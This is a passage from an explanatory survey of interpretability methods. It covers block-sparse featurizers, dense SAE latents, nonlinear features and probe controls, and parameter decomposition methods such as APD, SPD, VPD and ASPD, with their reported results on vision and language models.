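Boosting a single latent also often steers the model weakly. Suppose an activation represents Monday, at (1, 0), and a researcher adds the Thursday direction, (−0.90, 0.43). The result, (0.10, 0.43), is at an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and less than half as far from the centre as any real day. To reach Thursday, the researcher would have to remove Monday as well, or instead rotate the activation around the circle.

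This account of instability is well supported, because comparing SAEs tests it fairly directly. It is more of a hypothesis as an explanation for weak steering effects, since absorption or a badly placed latent could also cause them.

### Choosing blocks of directions

If a feature occupies a subspace, a dictionary's entries could be subspaces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls this a block-sparse featurizer.

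1. The encoder computes a few coordinates for each block, which may be negative.
2. It measures the length of each block's list of coordinates, keeps a fixed number of the longest, and sets the other blocks to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the remaining coordinates by their directions and adds up the results.

Sparsity therefore applies to the choice of blocks, not to the coordinates inside them. For the days of the week, one two-dimensional block would have length 1 on every day and its angle would give the day, so there is no longer a reason to prefer seven latents.

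Fel and colleagues first tested three versions of the method on artificial sums of known shapes. The best-matching block explained between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, close to the ceiling of 99%, while a TopK SAE explained about 53%. But they built these data to match the method's assumption, so the result mainly shows that blocks work when that assumption is true.

One experiment measured how many bits it takes to describe a real activation to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits because one label selects several directions. For example, choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. In DINOv3, a vision model, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

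In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block covered curves at every angle, whereas researchers had previously found separate neurons and SAE latents for different angles. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block changed the generated object, in one case a pretzel, but kept it recognisable.

All of these tests were on vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks applied directly to language would be a poor match. Blocks can also fragment features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) cites work by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which single factors in artificial data still split across blocks. Chang and Krutsylo reduced this fragmentation in DINOv3 by using labelled objects to guide training, and the benefit extended to some categories left unlabelled. However, the method needs some labels to start from, and many features of interest have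 none.

### Results in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the block idea on a language model, GPT-2 small. They trained 4,096 blocks of six directions each, with 20 blocks active per token, and compared them with SAEs that had the same total number of directions and the same number of active coordinates.

| Measure on GPT-2 small | Blocks | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter features fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
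| Average absorption in families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result is the most persuasive because the test scored individual coordinates for both methods. The test on families scored a whole block against single latents, which favours blocks. The two methods also differed in how they scaled their inputs and started training, so some of the gain may not come from blocks. The lower interpretability score is unsurprising because one description has to cover everything a block represents.

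The steering test on Mistral-7B had good controls. Removing the month block from an activation cut the probability that the model would output a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from that block raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors and vectors from the weekday block never raised it above 8.3%. The block therefore affects month names specifically, but the test did not measure whether moving around the circle inside it selects the right month.

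### Features active on most tokens

The other assumption behind SAEs is that each feature is active on only a few tokens. Position within a sentence is an exception, because a model needs it at every token to predict where the sentence will end. The sparsity penalty therefore applies to this feature on every token. Since latents cannot be negative, an SAE also needs two latents with opposite directions to represent positions before and after the middle.

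Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among "dense" latents, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens. To check whether dense latents were artefacts of training, they removed the subspace those latents covered from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones.

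Some dense latents tracked distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had added only as formatting. One opposing pair closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair made the model's predictions more certain.

The retraining test shows that the dense signal is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. There is causal evidence for the uncertainty pair, but the evidence for position is mostly correlational.

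Some dense latents are probably artefacts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 512 active latents per token on GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 dimensions. These SAEs learned many dense latents that seemed less interpretable. With so many latents active at once, an SAE can reconstruct activations well simply by assigning latents to the directions in which activations vary most.

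### Nonlinear features and the danger of flexible probes

The clearest evidence that some features are not linearly readable comes from small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest ones used the size of a token's contribution, rather than its direction, to mark the token's place in the sequence.

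A simplified version shows why a linear reader fails. Suppose a sequence has two tokens, each either A or B. An A adds 1 to the activation if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, while a B adds nothing. The sequences BB, BA, AB and AA then give 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. In that order the second token is B, A, B, A, so no single cutoff separates the sequences ending in A from those ending in B. A reader could recover the second token only by working out the first and subtracting its contribution. Larger networks in the same study did have linear representations, so networks may use this solution when they are short of space.

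Dooms and colleagues looked for nonlinear structure in the language model Qwen 3.5. Their latents can add up the squares of an activation's projections onto several directions, so a single latent can respond equally to every point on a circle. Latents that combined several squared projections reconstructed activations better than latents with only one. But the researchers did not test whether removing or altering the latents changed the model's behaviour, and better reconstruction alone does not show that the model uses this structure.

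Looking for nonlinear features requires more flexible probes, so Open Philanthropy's warning about such probes matters more here. Suppose a model stores "this is French" and "this is a question" along two separate directions. A flexible probe can learn to detect text that is either French or a question but not both, even if the model never computes that combination.

The two controls that Open Philanthropy suggested catch different mistakes. If a probe scores nearly as well when each word has a fixed random label, it is flexible enough to memorise words. If it scores nearly as well on a network with random weights, it can work out the property from the input without using anything the network learned.

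A probe can pass both controls and still mislead, because it may combine ingredients that the trained network represents but never combines itself. Steering is a stronger test. A researcher changes the activation until the probe's output flips, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted and whether random changes of the same size have less effect. Csordás and colleagues did something similar when they used the learned sizes to replace stored tokens. In the French example, the change would have to affect behaviour that depends on the combination, and do so beyond the effect of changing either ingredient alone.

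## The case for decomposing weights instead of activations

An activation depends on both the network and the text it is processing. Structure in the data can therefore look like structure in the model, which is why Chughtai and Bushnaq warn about studying one layer at a time. Suppose a layer just copies its input, and the inputs form separate clusters for French, German and Spanish text. An SAE trained on the layer's output will probably learn a latent for each language, although the layer does nothing that depends on language. The clusters don't appear in the layer's weights, because a matrix that copies its input is the same whatever the input is.

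In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about transcoders. If a layer multiplies its input by a single matrix, a transcoder can keep splitting its latents and become sparser each time, even though the layer performs only one operation. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the weights. "Cat or car" would count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

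### Writing the weights as a sum

To find such mechanisms, researchers try to write the network's weights, θ, as a sum of parameter components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each component is a full set of weights, with zeros wherever it plays no part. Braun and colleagues set three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), each input should need as few of them as possible (minimality), and each should contain as little machinery as possible (simplicity). For example, one component, spread over several layers, might store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

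Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) appeared in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each weight component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains those components to reproduce the original output. A second loss keeps the sum of all components close to the original weights θ, and a third makes each component simpler.

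APD has been tested on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network stored five features in two dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can find at most two parts in this case, but APD found all five. The components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. With the neurons spread over two layers, APD still found the functions, but more of the components mixed two functions.

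APD was impractical for real models because each component was as large as the whole network. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. APD was also sensitive to its settings. One of these was the number of components active on a typical input, which researchers had to choose in advance but wouldn't know for a real model.

### Testing importance by random removal

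*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each made of two vectors, v and u. Given an activation x, a subcomponent computes the dot product of v with x and multiplies u by the result, so v is the direction it reads and u the direction it writes. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one subcomponent of it needs only 3,840. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can still separate mechanisms in superposition.

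SPD replaces the gradient estimates with causal importance, a score between 0 and 1 that a small trained network predicts for each subcomponent on each input. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its score and 1, and the output has to stay the same. The lower the score, the more of the subcomponent may be removed, up to all of it at a score of 0. A penalty pushes all the scores towards 0, so the predictor should give a subcomponent a high score only on inputs where the output depends on it.

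SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of the toy networks used to test APD and in two harder ones. But a mechanism may span several matrices, or need more than one direction within a matrix, as a curved feature would. SPD finds only the rank-one pieces, so researchers have to group them afterwards.

### Why every combination of unneeded parts must be removable

A small example shows why it isn't enough to remove all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and receives two types of input, A and B. We could split the weight into three parts: 2 for inputs of type A, 2 for inputs of type B, and −2. The parts add up to the original weight, the first part alone gives the right output on A, and the second alone gives the right output on B. But the network has only one mechanism, while the split contains two specialised ones and a third part to cancel the surplus.

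On an input of type A, the proposal marks the second and third parts as unneeded. If that were true, any combination of them could stay or go:

| Unneeded parts left in | Total weight on A |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| Only the 2 for type B | 4 |
| Only the −2 | 0 |

The last two rows are wrong, so the test rejects the proposal. Marking all three parts as needed would pass the test, but the importance penalty would be three times that of a single part of 2. Braun and colleagues had expected the faithfulness condition alone to prevent feature splitting. Including the −2 gets around that condition, but the removal test prevents this.

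Random removal can still miss errors that are small and numerous. Suppose a weight has 100 unneeded parts of +0.02 and 100 of −0.02. Multiplying each part by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the total weight by about 0.08, because most of the errors cancel. But keeping every positive part and removing every negative one shifts it by 2.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They published the method, called VPD, in April 2026. It writes each weight matrix W as

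W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to account for. VPD always treats Δ as unneeded, so the adversary can remove it too. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's output when the adversary chooses the removals |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals |
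| Importance minimality | High causal importance, so that few subcomponents count as needed |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are needed on many tokens |
| Delta penalty | The size of Δ |

The frequency penalty discourages a single subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes. Suppose a subcomponent is needed on 50 tokens in a batch, 25 for each purpose. Splitting it in two leaves the importance penalty at 50. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent needed on n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n), so the split lowers the total frequency penalty from about 284 to 235.

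A perfect adversary would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add small interference that normally cancels out, like the parts of ±0.02, but the adversary could always choose removals that stop it from cancelling. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to exploit systematic faults.

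### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The whole model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

With every subcomponent switched on, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the ones needed for each token switched on, it rose to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The smaller set therefore leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

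Extra capacity did not lead to more splitting. With anywhere from half to four times the original number of subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000), while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the best evidence that the removal test works as intended.

A follow-up comparison of directions is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger version, compared with 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. But VPD subcomponents match poorly even between runs that differ only in random seed, where their best matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, against 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case the subcomponents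 from a single run would be only one of several possible descriptions of its mechanisms.

The results on attention are more novel. An attention score depends on a query from the current token and a key from an earlier one. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so each score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. One pair in the second layer directs attention to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent is needed on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%, so VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always active. Both subcomponents are spread over several attention heads, so studying the heads one at a time would have revealed only fragments of this mechanism. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to the recent past in every head that had relied on it.

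### How it compares with transcoders

VPD's advantage over transcoders disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the model's final output as well. In the initial comparison, VPD increased the model's loss less for a given number of active units, but it was trained to preserve the final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. After the change, the best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

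However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. For those trained on the original model's activations at every layer, the increase in loss rose to around 3 when each transcoder's errors carried over to the next layer. Those trained with errors carrying over did badly on the original model's activations, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition.

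This result supports the claim that VPD stays closer to the original computation, but part of its advantage comes from how it was trained. Its training used random partial removals, including cases similar to all of the test conditions. The comparison did not include a transcoder trained on a similar mixture.

VPD's own robustness has limits. The table shows how much the adversary could change the model's output probabilities by removing only subcomponents that VPD labels as unneeded.

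| Adversary's search steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it only for removals that someone might realistically make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology. That is sensible for editing, but it guarantees less than the definition of causal importance seems to imply.

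The compute required may also be an obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose.

### Graphs of weight components

Like transcoder latents, subcomponents can be the nodes of an attribution graph. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, used the adversary to check each candidate set, and ended up with a graph of 150 subcomponents. In the most influential pathway, the layers carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost". Another pathway detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

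Without the adversary, the same procedure produced a graph of only six subcomponents, almost all from those two pathways. These six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but this fell below 0.0005 when the adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on. The six can produce the answer, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses competing answers. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work that searches for small circuits by masking everything else. Their own larger graph is also incomplete, since it gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the adversary.

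These graphs can show why a model attends to a word, which the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues could not. For the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. One attention layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v", which helps trigger a query for opening brackets in the next layer. When the researchers removed that next layer's attention outputs from the original model, it still predicted a closing bracket, but not the right kind. The probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

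Even so, an attribution graph describes only part of the computation. Each edge is a single number, calculated much as in the transcoder graphs but also multiplied by the source's causal importance. It shows how strongly the source influenced the target on one prompt, not how the target would respond to other values of the source, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The number can also be misleading when an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one word. A small change in the source then barely affects the head, so the edge is close to zero, but removing the source entirely might redirect the head.

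### Editing a weight by hand

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, a researcher should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training, but it also had some effect on other text.

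The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. The researchers picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the experiment shows that such an edit is possible, not that it would usually work.

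### Tying weights back to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations can help choose between them. Their method, ASPD (September 2026), learns a sparse dictionary of activations, much like an SAE, and pairs each latent with a rank-one weight component that is switched on only when the latent is active. The active components must reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

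They also claim that a transcoder is a special case of weight decomposition. A transcoder latent has an encoder direction v and a decoder direction u. When active, it outputs u multiplied by the dot product of v with the input, as a rank-one subcomponent does. The transcoder's threshold determines which of these subcomponents are active.

The claim holds only if the pieces don't have to add up to the original weights. Suppose the weight is again 2 and a transcoder replaces it with two latents. The first has v = 1 and u = 2 and is active on positive inputs. The second has v = −1 and u = −2 and is active on negative inputs. The output is always twice the input, as with the original weight, but each latent contributes a weight of uv = 2, so the pieces add up to 4. ASPD drops both the faithfulness condition and the removal test, so it is a weight decomposition only in this looser sense.

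Cao and colleagues compared the methods with an intruder test, in which a language model sees four examples that activate a component and one that activates a different component, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
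| VPD, ignoring importance of 0.1 or less | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On the two larger models, VPD was barely distinguishable from guessing, which is a serious problem for a method whose main promise is to explain larger networks. But each score comes from a single weight matrix, whose type and depth differ between models. Cao and colleagues also used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models, although VPD's creators say the importance penalty often needs tuning. A version that adjusted this penalty automatically still did poorly on the larger models, so bad tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

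The intruder test measures whether a component is active in similar contexts, not whether the network contains that component. ASPD should do well on it because a sparse dictionary of activations determines when each component is active. For the same reason, Chughtai and Bushnaq's warning about structure in the data applies to ASPD. VPD's predictor also uses activations, but VPD tests the predictions by removing weights and checking the model's output.

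Cao and colleagues ran causal tests by deleting the components that most affected a chosen latent of a separately trained SAE, then measuring how much of the resulting change was in that latent. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD did 6.7 times as well as deleting random components, while VPD did slightly worse than random. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change was in the target latent.

One experiment with ASPD tested how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified an attention head that helps the model avoid repeating "John". Removing one pair of ASPD's query and key components from the weights largely suppressed that head's attention pattern. Compared with an intruder score, this is more direct evidence that some ASPD components correspond to parts of the network's computation.

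Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's requirements to their transcoder. On Qwen-3-8B, its intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the pieces had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 with random removal. The transcoder may have been easy to interpret partly because it could fit patterns in the data instead of the network's own structure. Or the removal test may not suit a transcoder, which they could adapt only to random removal, not to the adversary. They still think the test is valuable because it prevents feature splitting, and they leave adapting it to ASPD for future work.
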